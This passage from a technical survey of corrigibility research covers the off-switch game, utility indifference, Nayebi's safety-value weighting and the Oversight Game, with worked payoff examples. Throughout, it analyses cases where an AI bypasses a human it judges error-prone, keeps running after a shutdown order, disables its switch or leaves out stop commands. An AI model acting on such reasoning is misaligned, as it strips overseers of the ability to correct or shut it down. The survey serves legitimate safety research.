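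Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistant trained with the combined piKL human on 16 real people. Each person built the same house in four conditions: alone, with this assistant, with one trained only to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. The participants needed significantly fewer actions with the piKL-trained assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Nobody had told them anything about the assistants, or even whether they differed. The assistant could therefore help people who knew neither its policy nor its prior, because its model of them was good enough. Its prior was also close to correct by design, since the participants' houses came from the same collection as the training houses.

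## The off-switch game: what the AI must believe about the person at the switch

A robot cannot fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so a robot with almost any goal has some reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a small assistance game in which the robot prefers to leave the switch alone. The robot does not know whether its plan is good for the human, but she does, so it gains by letting her decide.

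The proof is short and requires less shared knowledge than most assistance games. The human does not have to know the robot's prior or how it interprets her actions. But the guarantee depends on the robot believing that she will use the switch well.

### The game and the proof

The robot has a single plan, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act on the plan without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either switches it off or lets it go ahead. Both receive the same payoff.

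| | Human switches it off | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Robot waits | 0 | U |
| Robot acts | U | U |
| Robot switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability, in the robot's view, that the human lets the plan go ahead if it is worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)·U], averaged over the robot's belief about U. The proof takes three steps:

1. A rational human lets the plan go ahead if U ≥ 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].
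2. Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0.
3. Therefore E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0), and the right-hand side is the value of the better of acting and switching off.

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

Steps 2 and 3 hold whatever the robot believes about U, so a wrong prior cannot make another option better than waiting. Step 1 depends on the robot believing that the human knows U and will choose accordingly. She needs to know very little about the robot, because once it is waiting, stopping bad plans and allowing good ones is a dominant strategy for her. The proof therefore uses one level of knowledge, the robot's knowledge of her policy, and needs neither a common prior nor common knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the robot the distribution from which U is drawn, but the theorem would hold without this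 assumption.

If the robot thinks the switch goes off at random, it has no incentive to wait for the person's decision. Suppose it believes the plan will go ahead with probability p whatever U is. Waiting is then worth p·E[U], which is never more than max(E[U], 0). This is true even if the person and the switch are the same as before, because the robot no longer expects to learn anything from her decision.

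Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem of decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why this may not make an AI defer: it might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The second reason applies whenever the human can make mistakes.

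### A human who makes mistakes

The numbers in this example are our own. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability q whatever U is. Waiting is worth

0.6 · (1 − q) · 10 + 0.4 · q · (−10) = 6 − 10q.

Acting is worth 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth 6 − 10q. The robot defers only if 6 − 10q ≥ 2, which means it must believe that q is at most 0.4. If it is unsure about q, it uses its average estimate, because the value of waiting is linear in q.

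The true error rate does not enter the robot's decision. It affects only what the human receives if the robot waits.

| Robot's belief about q | True q | Robot's choice | Human's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Waits | 5.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | Waits | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | Acts | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Acts | 2 |

In the second row, the robot defers to a human who is no better than a coin toss, and she would have done better if it had ignored her. In the third, the robot bypasses the human even though she is right 19 times out of 20.

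A human can also lose by misjudging what the robot believes about her. Suppose her true error rate is 0.05 and she could do the job herself for a payoff of 4. If she thinks the robot trusts her judgement, she expects 5.5 and gives it the job. But if the robot believes her error rate is 0.5, it acts without waiting for her and she gets 2, which is 2 less than if she had done the job herself. If she instead wrongly expects the robot to act without waiting, she does the job herself and gets 4 when she could have had 5.5.

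Becoming a better overseer may not help her either. Suppose she errs 45% of the time, and a training course would reduce this to 5% but lower her payoff by 1. Before the course, the robot acts and she gets 2. If it learns of her improvement, it starts to wait, and she gets 5.5 − 1 = 4.5. If it does not, it still acts, and she gets 2 − 1 = 1. To decide whether to take the course, she needs to know whether the robot will learn of her improvement. The theorem does not cover this second level of knowledge, but anyone who relies on the off switch needs it.

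The robot's confidence in its plan also matters. If it thinks the plan is good with probability p and the person errs with probability q, waiting is worth 10(p − q) and acting is worth 20p − 10. The robot waits only if q is at most the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the chance that its own best guess is wrong. It therefore defers only to someone it thinks is no more likely to err than it is. At p = 0.99, it will bypass anyone it expects to be wrong more than 1% of the time.

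This can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. They also studied a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. She lets a plan go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β is 0 for a rational human and grows as she becomes more random. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

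Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss her overruling would cause if it happened at random. The first term grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and as her decisions follow U more closely. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, removed the assumptions about the shapes of these distributions and proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

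A designer might try to strengthen deference by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more plans to choose from. The robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, so a robot that has learned a great deal about what people want should be nearly certain of it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) repeats the warning that a robot that is too certain of what people want, and knows the human is irrational, has less reason to defer.

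### A wrong model of what people want

Certainty would be harmless if it were always justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines AIs that are certain of something false because of a programming error. CIRL is the original name for assistance games. In Carey's games, the human gives orders and the AI decides whether to follow them, expecting her to order the best action at least 99% of the time.

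A parameter θ, known only to the human, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The AI does not know that such an error is possible.

A faulty AI values the risky course at 2 or 54, depending on θ, and the safe one at 1. It therefore takes the risky course whatever the human orders, even if her orders have revealed the true value of θ. θ is 1 in 5% of cases, and the result is then −50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever policy she follows. Adding an option to shut down halfway, worth 0, does not help, because the faulty AI still expects at least 2 from carrying on.

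The earlier theorems assume that the AI correctly updates its beliefs about the human's goals. Carey's AI cannot, because it interprets θ through the wrong reward function. In game-theoretic terms, the human and the AI disagree about the rules, but the AI is certain that they agree. More evidence about θ does not reveal the error.

Carey says that a wrong prior could cause the same failure after a trivial modification, but does not write out an example. The off-switch game provides one, again with our own numbers. Let U be +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, as before, but let the robot be certain that U is +10. If the robot also thinks the human never errs, it is indifferent between waiting and acting. If it thinks she errs one time in a thousand, it values waiting at 9.99 and acting at 10, so it acts. The human then gets 2 on average, but would have got 5.99 if the robot had waited.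 A robot with the right prior and the same doubt about her would have waited.

Carey then considers an AI with a built-in rule that makes it obey any order to shut down. The human can now order the safe course first and shutdown afterwards. She gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if a faulty AI can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where she can press the button, it will. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it works properly. A reward equal to what the AI would otherwise have expected works if avoiding the button leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the AI slightly better off.

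Making the AI check its own model is also hard. Milli and colleagues proposed that an AI follow orders for a fixed period, test whether its model predicts them, and defer permanently if it does not. Carey describes an AI that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. Its model predicts every order perfectly, so the AI passes the test, stops deferring and chooses the bad action every time. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can verify, rather than on a correct prior and reward function throughout the system.

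### More rounds, harder plans and costly questions

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) changed three other assumptions of the off-switch game: that it lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that asking her carries no penalty. They wanted to know whether the robot would remain corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down without resistance.

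Suppose the game has 100 rounds and the robot has two possible plans. It proposes the first, and the human tells it to switch off. If this were the only round, the robot would lose nothing by obeying. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the second plan in the next. Freedman and Gleave restore obedience by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the plan but leaves the robot on. An order to switch off then means that no other plan is worth proposing, so the robot has no reason to disobey.

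This repair requires more shared understanding than the original game. The robot has to believe that the human knows how it will interpret each answer, and that she knows the value of plans it has not yet proposed. If she orders a shutdown only because something looks wrong, the robot will draw a conclusion she did not intend. If it thinks people often give such orders, it may again do better to stay on.

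In a longer game, the human may also have to judge plans with many steps, some of which depend on her later answers. Freedman and Gleave expect her to make more mistakes as plans get longer, which gives a robot that knows this more reason to ignore her. It could ask her about one small step at a time, but that takes many more questions. In our earlier example, if each question lowers the payoff by c and the human never errs, waiting is worth 6 − c and acting is worth 2, so the robot asks only if c is at most 4. If the plan is good with probability 0.99, waiting is worth 9.9 − c and acting is worth 9.8, so it asks only if c is at most 0.1. Freedman and Gleave point out that people might prefer a household robot that skips such questions to one that asks permission before it picks up each mug.

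They also argue that the robots in their examples fail mildly. These robots tend to pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan the human has just rejected. This describes their examples reasonably well, but not Carey's faulty AI, which goes straight to the outcome worth −50.

One commenter on the post argued that the accuracy of the robot's model matters more than whether the human is rational, and that the human can make mistakes as long as the robot knows exactly how her actions depend on her goals and does not rule out her true goals in advance. Our calculation supports this if the aim is a high payoff, since a robot that knows q always picks the best option. But an accurate model does not guarantee obedience, because a robot that correctly believes q is 0.5 will bypass the human.

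The same reader doubted that small steps are always safe to judge, because a person shown the bits that an AI wants to send over the internet would not know what the bits would do. The reader also noted that an assistance game lets people correct the AI's beliefs about its goal but not the way it forms those beliefs. One author agreed that wrong models of people are a severe problem and, since nobody can remove every error, preferred systems that stay uncertain about the model itself.

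The other author replied that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that strict corrigibility may be neither attainable nor desirable. But the reply includes an example that supports Carey. A robot that is convinced you love vanilla ice cream will not believe you when you ask for chocolate, and may decide that you are reluctant to admit you like something so plain. People often object to a plan because the robot has misunderstood them, and a robot that is certain of its model will find some other explanation for the objection.

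### When each side sees something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. But an AI that has read a large body of code, or has sensors its operator lacks, may know things she does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets each side see a different part of the situation. The AI can still act, switch itself off or wait, and if it waits, the human decides.

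In the paper's main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI has code that is equally likely to be legacy (made for 1.0) or modern (made for 2.0), and only the AI knows which. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
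| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always waits. If the human has version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The human keeps the same policy, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest the pair can achieve.

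The AI bypasses a rational human who has exactly the same goals because she would refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and accept it on version 2.0, where it doesn't.

Garber and colleagues proved that if the AI sees nothing that the human could not work out for herself, some best pair of policies has the AI always wait for her decision. If instead the human sees nothing that the AI could not work out, some best pair has it never wait. The same results follow when one side can send the other a full account of what it has seen. Garber and colleagues also found counterexamples showing that informing the human better, telling the AI less or opening a channel between them does not always increase deference.

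### How helpful changes can reduce deference

In a variant of the file-deletion game, the human's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

First suppose the human sees only the first digit of her version. She refuses if it is 1 and agrees if it is 2. With type A code, waiting gives the 3 from version 2.0, while acting gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. With type B code, waiting again gives 3, while acting gives −5 + 3 + 3 = 1. So the AI always waits, and the expected payoff is 6/6 = 1.

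If she can now see the full version number, her best policy is to refuse on 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0. This policy is ideal for type B code, where it avoids the −5 and totals 6. For type A code, it rejects the +1 and accepts the −2, so it totals only 1, while acting without asking totals 2. The AI therefore stops asking about type A code, and the expected payoff rises to 8/6 = 4/3. Because she does not know the code type, she has to use one policy for both types, and her new information made that policy better for type B and worse for type A.

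The AI may also defer less when it knows less. In another example, an AI can see how many bugs a programmer's code has and must decide whether to try to fix them. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

The novice agrees when asked and the expert refuses. An AI that can tell all three cases apart waits if there are few or some bugs, and acts if there are many because that helps both kinds of programmer. If it cannot tell some from many, it has to treat those two cases alike. Waiting in both gains 3 + 4 = 7 and acting in both gains 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8, so it acts in both and waits only when there are few bugs.

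Letting the AI send messages can have the same effect. In the next example, the human sees one of four equally likely signals and the AI sees one of three, the third of which can be as common as we like. Each entry below is the payoff from acting multiplied by the probability of the AI's signal, so the expected payoff is a quarter of the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead.

| Human's signal | AI's signal 1 | AI's signal 2 | AI's signal 3 |
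|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

We changed one of Garber and colleagues' numbers from 1 to 1.5. With the original number and two messages, the AI can do just as well by always waiting. Their conclusion holds with 1.5.

If the AI can't send any information, it always waits. The human agrees only on her fourth signal, which gives a sum of 30, while acting on signal 3 and waiting on the others would give 29.5. If the AI can choose between two messages, it uses them to distinguish signals 1 and 2, which are worth 15 each once she knows which one it has seen. That leaves no separate message for signal 3. Waiting on signal 3 and sending one of the same two messages would add 9 to the sum, while acting adds 9.5, so the AI acts. Since signal 3 can be very common, the AI may go from always waiting to almost never waiting. With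 a third message, it always waits again, because the human can learn everything it has seen.

In Garber and colleagues' last example, the human can send the AI either one of two messages or none at all. When she can send a message, the best policies have the AI wait in 40% of cases and act without her approval in 20%. When she can't, it waits in only 20% of cases and switches itself off in the other 80%, so it never bypasses her. If the aim is to prevent an AI from bypassing people, the version without messages is therefore safer, even though the AI defers less often. We calculated these percentages from the policies that Garber and colleagues give.

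These examples show that no general rule connects better information with more deference. They do not show how often better information reduces deference, and Garber and colleagues ask whether such cases are common in practice. In each example, the human's expected payoff is at least as high after either side gains information or messages, because the two sides always play a best pair of policies. Bypassing her is bad in these games only if the payoff omits something she cares about, which Garber and colleagues consider likely for real preferences.

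### What the two sides still have to share

Garber and colleagues drop the assumption that the human sees everything, but keep most of the others. The human and the AI want the same thing and have the same prior over situations, and the structure of the game is common knowledge. The human is rational, asking her carries no penalty, and the game lasts one round. They leave the case of different priors to future work.

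A best pair of policies may also require each side to know the other's policy. If the AI waits only when the code is modern, a human who knows its policy can infer from its waiting that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues tested what happens if she ignores this clue and decides only from her own observations. They consider this more realistic because finding a best pair of policies is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. The version-number and bug examples give the same results, so deference can fall even without hidden signalling.

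But giving the human more information can now make the outcome worse. In one example, the situation has two parts, and the AI sees only the second. A human who ignores the clue gets an average payoff of 1/3 if she sees the first part exactly and 1/2 if she sees it roughly. With the coarser view, she approves a wider range of actions, and the AI can switch itself off when it knows one of them would be bad. An AI that wanted to help her would therefore have a reason to keep her less informed.

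In our own calculation for the file-deletion game, the expected payoff also falls when the human and the AI lack a common prior. Suppose the human wrongly thinks 90% of the AI's code is legacy code and infers nothing from the AI's decision to wait. On version 1.0 she values running the code at 0.9 · 3 − 0.1 · 5 = 2.2, so she agrees. On version 2.0 she values it at −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, so she refuses. If the AI assumes she shares its prior, it runs legacy code and waits for her decision on modern code. She then approves modern code on version 1.0, which it crashes, and rejects it on version 2.0, where it works. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 − 5)/4 = −3/4, compared with 7/4 when the priors agree.

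She and the AI would have avoided some or all of this loss if either had known more about the other. If she knew the AI's policy, she could infer from its waiting that the code was modern, and her prior would no longer matter. If instead the AI knew about her mistaken prior, it would wait with legacy code, which she judges correctly on both versions, and would not run modern code, for a payoff of 3/4.

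The AI and the human can also fail to coordinate when several pairs of policies are equally good, as with the red and green lights for tea and coffee. Garber and colleagues give a game with four equally likely states, in which each side sees either 1 or 2. Acting is worth 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they match. In one best pair of policies, the AI acts on 1 and waits on 2, and the human agrees on 1 and refuses on 2. The other best pair swaps the numbers. Each pair earns 3/4 on average. By our calculation, if the AI follows the first pair and the human follows the second, they average 0. If the AI always acted without consulting the human, the average would be 1/2.

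*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a similar failure in a warehouse. The model adapts *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI chooses whether to ask and a human chooses whether to oversee. A robot is about to make a fast grasp from a high shelf. It has seen that a bracket is damaged and that the stack will probably fall, but the operator cannot see this. The grasp is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is unsound, and both she and the robot start with a probability of 0.3 that it is unsound. Asking carries a penalty of 100.

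The operator values the grasp at 0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = 49, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot knows this, and asking would lower the value by 100 without changing her decision, so it does not ask and carries out a grasp it knows is harmful. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the grasp when it asked. Tong calculates that this would be worth 96 more on average than never asking, even though the robot thinks there is only an even chance that the operator has these values.

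In Tong's model, the beliefs that both sides can derive from public events are common knowledge in every round. Yet both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If the operator ignores questions, the robot has no reason to ask, and if it never asks, she has no reason to change her policy. Over repeated rounds, she may learn from accidents that this robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also start asking even though this lowers its payoff, so that she takes the question as a warning and is ready to intervene from the next round.

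## Corrigibility built into the agent's goals or its controls

In the off-switch game, an AI defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision, so its deference depends on its model of that person. Other designs are meant to remove this dependence. One compensates the AI for being shut down, another ranks deference above every other goal, and a third leaves the trained AI as it is and adds a layer of controls with its own reward. None of these designs requires the AI to be uncertain about what people want.

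### Compensation for shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, unless it does not care whether the explosives go off.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned this idea into a model with three steps. The AI takes an action a. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI observes which. Finally, the AI acts again. The programmers have written two utility functions, which give a number to each course of events. N describes the AI's normal task and may contain mistakes, while S rewards shutting down. Soares and colleagues wanted to combine them into one function U under which the AI

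1. shuts down after a press,
2. has no reason to prevent a press,
3. has no reason to cause one,
4. builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise pursues N.

Simply using S after a press and N otherwise does not work. If the AI expects less from S than from N, it will make sacrifices to stop people from pressing the button. If it expects more from S, it may do harm on purpose so that they press it. Soares and colleagues therefore added a correction f:

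U = N without a press, and U = S + f(a) after a press, where

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a].

The correction subtracts the value the AI expects from S and adds the value it would have expected from N. Once the programmers have pressed the button, f is fixed, so the AI's last action maximises S and it shuts down. Before that, the expected value of U is E[N | no press, a] whether or not a press is coming. The AI therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

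This argument works whatever the AI believes about the programmers, even if its beliefs are false. The programmers need not be rational, and the AI learns nothing about its goal from a press. But f has to be calculated from the AI's own expectations. Suppose a designer expects 8 from N and 0 from S and fixes f at 8. If the AI expects 10 from N, a press leaves it 2 worse off, so it would give up as much as 0.2 to make a press ten percentage points less likely. Soares and colleagues point out that the correct f also changes over time. An AI that started out indifferent and then won the lottery would have a new reason to resist shutdown, so it has to keep recalculating f.

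### When people press the button, and why

The AI's beliefs about the programmers can change everything it does before a press, but not whether it obeys them. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the AI only watches, it expects 5. If it can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, then the absence of a press guarantees heads, so E[N | no press] is 10 and the AI builds the arm. The arm's press counts like any other because the model does not include who pressed the button or why.

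The same thing can happen when people press the button. In an example of our own, a gamble is worth 100 with probability 0.1 and −100 otherwise, and a safe plan is worth 50. An AI that thinks the programmers press at random values the gamble at −80 and chooses the safe plan. If it knows they press whenever the gamble fails, it values the gamble at 100 and takes it. Knowing its overseers better makes this AI more reckless because it ignores the failures they would catch. If the programmers instead tend to press after what the AI considers good news, it has a reason to change that tendency. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might solve this problem but left it to later work.

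They considered the fourth requirement harder to meet. Suppose the AI is writing software for construction machines. With our numbers, adding a stop command lowers N from 100 to 99. Leaving it out lowers S from 0 to −1,000 if someone presses the button, but it also raises f from 99 to 1,100, which fully offsets the AI's loss. The AI therefore leaves the command out, however dangerous the machines would be after a press.

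The construction also assumes that the programmers can write S, an assumption Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. An AI constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped its machines immediately, but dismantling the building first could keep parts of the AI running for days. The programmers and the AI need the same idea of what shutting down means before anyone presses the button.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any shutdown request made in specified circumstances. It also allows the AI to encourage such a request, since this may be desirable when the AI's own actions would lead to catastrophe. This version of the problem is more realistic, but the AI and the human now have to agree on what counts as a request and which circumstances qualify. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a construction that applies to any goal and meets the first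 three requirements and the fifth, with an extension for the fourth.

### Deference ranked above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) rewards the AI directly for deferring. It modifies Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game so that the AI can send messages, and acting without waiting also disables the switch. The AI's utility is α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with positive, decreasing weights.

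| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 if the AI waits, −1 if it acts or switches itself off |
| U₂, access to the switch | Minus the change in the AI's probability that the switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if everything it tells the human is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, caution | Minus the average change in a list of side measures, such as the power supply |
| U₅, the task | The ordinary payoff, between −B and B |

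If c is the size of the smallest penalty that U₄ can impose, the weights must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅, and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

Nayebi proved that every optimal policy then waits for the human, preserves the off switch, doesn't lie and minimizes side effects. Among the policies that do all this, the optimal ones perform best on the task.

If the AI waits, its utility is at least α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅, even if it also lies, has the worst possible side effects and gets the worst task payoff. If it acts or switches itself off, its utility is at most −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅, and the first condition ensures that this is less. Waiting is therefore a dominant strategy. The AI does not need to know the human's prior or policy, and it waits no matter how often she makes mistakes.

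The theorem also has a version for components that the AI has learned imperfectly. Let ε₁ be the largest error in its total utility over all possible histories, and ε₂ the amount by which its policy falls short of the best one. Define the margins Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ and Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅. The probability that the AI fails to wait, lies or causes avoidable side effects is then at most

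(ε₂ + 4ε₁)(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

For example, let B be 10, c be 0.5 and the weights be 150, 100, 80, 60 and 1. The margins are 60, 80 and 10, so if both errors are 0.05, the bound is about 3.2%. But an error of 0.05 is very small when the largest weight is 150, and the errors have to stay that small in every possible history. Nayebi's abstract describes the result in terms of mean-squared error, which can be small even if the AI badly misjudges a rare case.

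### What the five components take for granted

The theorem shows that the AI will wait for the human's answer, but it assumes, as a rule of the game, that the AI shuts down if she answers "off".

U₂ is meant to detect a broken switch, but Nayebi's definition of the shutdown states makes this impossible. The switch counts as working if an "off" answer leads to a shutdown state, and every state that an "off" answer leads to counts as a shutdown state. U₂ is therefore always zero. The proof that the AI waits does not depend on U₂, but a real system would need an independent definition of being off.

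U₃ assumes that the AI and the human give each sentence the same meaning, and that whoever scores the sentences knows the facts, including facts the AI cannot observe. Soares and colleagues argued earlier against adding penalties for deception to an AI's goals, because an AI that still gains from misleading people has a reason to look for methods that the definition of deception does not cover. Nayebi's weights prevent any task reward from outweighing the loss from lying, but a true but misleading sentence still receives the full U₃ score, and only U₄ might penalise it.

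The human's instructions also have to be clear. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which also ranks shutdown above the task, notes that such rankings are much harder to apply when instructions are vague and outcomes are uncertain.

Deference alone does not make the AI useful. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything, so she always gets −2 even though the AI defers perfectly. To guarantee the human an average payoff of at least zero, Nayebi assumes that shutting down at the start is worth at least zero on average, and that the human switches the AI off whenever acting has a lower expected value than shutting down, given what she has seen and heard. She can calculate the expected value of acting only if she has the right prior and knows when the AI would send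 each message.

In the file-deletion game, if the AI always waits and says nothing, the average payoff is 1 when the human has the correct prior. By our calculation, it falls to −1/2 when she wrongly expects 90% legacy code, even though the AI is equally deferential in both cases. If the AI truthfully tells her which code it has and she understands, they earn 2 whatever her prior.

### Many rounds and modified agents

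The AI's beliefs about the human can matter again when the game has many rounds. Let γ again be the discount factor. Suppose the AI expects the human to switch it off if it waits, and that U₁ is zero once it is off. Counting only U₁, waiting gains α₁ once. Acting loses α₁ now, but if the AI can then wait and get approval in every later round, it gains α₁γ/(1 − γ) from those rounds. Acting is then better than waiting if γ is above 2/3.

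Nayebi's theorem for many rounds excludes our example by requiring every margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. According to the paper's appendix, the weights can be chosen to meet this requirement only if γ is below 1/3, or lower still if c is less than 1. We calculate a stricter limit of 1/10, because the conditions on the weights make M greater than 4.5α₄, while Δ₃ is less than α₄. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards. But a cap also limits what the AI can gain from one safe move, so capping cannot satisfy the requirement if γ is 1/2 or more.

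The bound on the probability of failure over T rounds also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹. If γ is below 1/10, this factor grows about tenfold or more with each round, so the bound soon exceeds 1 unless the errors are tiny.

These results apply only while the AI still has the five components, and an attacker might change them. Nayebi proved that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if the program halts and otherwise does nothing. An algorithm that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether any program halts, which is impossible.

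A designer may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe. But a person who receives an AI that someone may have altered has no general method for checking whether it still has the policy she relies on.

Nayebi argues that it is feasible to check an agent over a limited number of steps by running it many times and estimating how often it misbehaves. The check is meant to establish that the probability of misbehavior is zero, but the test in the proof passes any agent with an estimated rate below 1/4, so one that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs would normally pass.

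### Choosing when to ask and when to oversee

*The Oversight Game* adds a control policy to a trained AI and leaves the AI's original goals and training unchanged. At each step, the AI proposes an action, and the control policy chooses whether to "play", which carries out the action, or "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the system down only if the policy chooses "ask" and she chooses to oversee.

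The main theorem requires a Markov potential game. Let Vᵢ be player i's expected total reward from a given state, πᵢ that player's policy and πⱼ the other player's. There must be a single function Φ, called the potential, such that for either player and any change of policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′

Vᵢ(πᵢ′, πⱼ) − Vᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ) = Φ(πᵢ′, πⱼ) − Φ(πᵢ, πⱼ).

The human's value is then Φ plus a term D that depends only on the AI's policy. The theorem also assumes that D does not increase when the AI asks instead of playing, which the paper calls the ask-burden assumption.

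Suppose the AI gains by switching from asking to playing in one state, while the human keeps her policy. Φ rises by the AI's gain. The human's value changes by that gain plus the change in D. Neither term is negative, so she does not lose.

Giving both players the same reward satisfies both assumptions. In *The Oversight Game*'s experiments with a simulated grid, the reward included penalties of 50 for an unsafe action, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing. We can apply these numbers to a single decision in which the proposed action is unsafe and the human's correction would make it safe.

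| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | −50 | −50.05 |
| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.15 |

The game has one equilibrium in which the AI asks and the human oversees, and another in which the AI plays and the human trusts it. If the human trusts the AI, both gain 0.1 when the AI switches from asking to playing, as the theorem guarantees, but the unsafe action goes ahead either way. A second theorem in the paper shows that the best pair of policies is safe and uses as little oversight as possible. But the learning method used in the experiments is only guaranteed to approach some equilibrium, which need not be the best one.

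Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the AI thinks the human will oversee with probability q, asking is worth 50q − 0.1 more than playing, so it asks if q is above 0.002. She oversees if she thinks the probability that it will ask is above 0.001. A little confidence in each other is enough here, but if the penalty for asking were 30, the AI would need q to be above 0.6. If the human could see the question before choosing and knew that the action was unsafe, she would always oversee, and the AI would only have to know this. *The Oversight Game* has them choose at the same time because people cannot watch every decision.

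In the experiments, the two sides adapted to each other's policies through training. One experiment used 144 tasks in which an AI uses software tools, for example to give guests access to a smart lock. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the AI and the human, and each learned separately from the shared reward. Across ten training runs, the AI asked in 99.4% of risky states and the model playing the human oversaw in 99.8%. In safe states, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%.

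The two models coordinated without communicating, but they had trained together. A real person would have habits that the AI had not encountered in training, and this kind of mismatch hurt the performance of Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistants.

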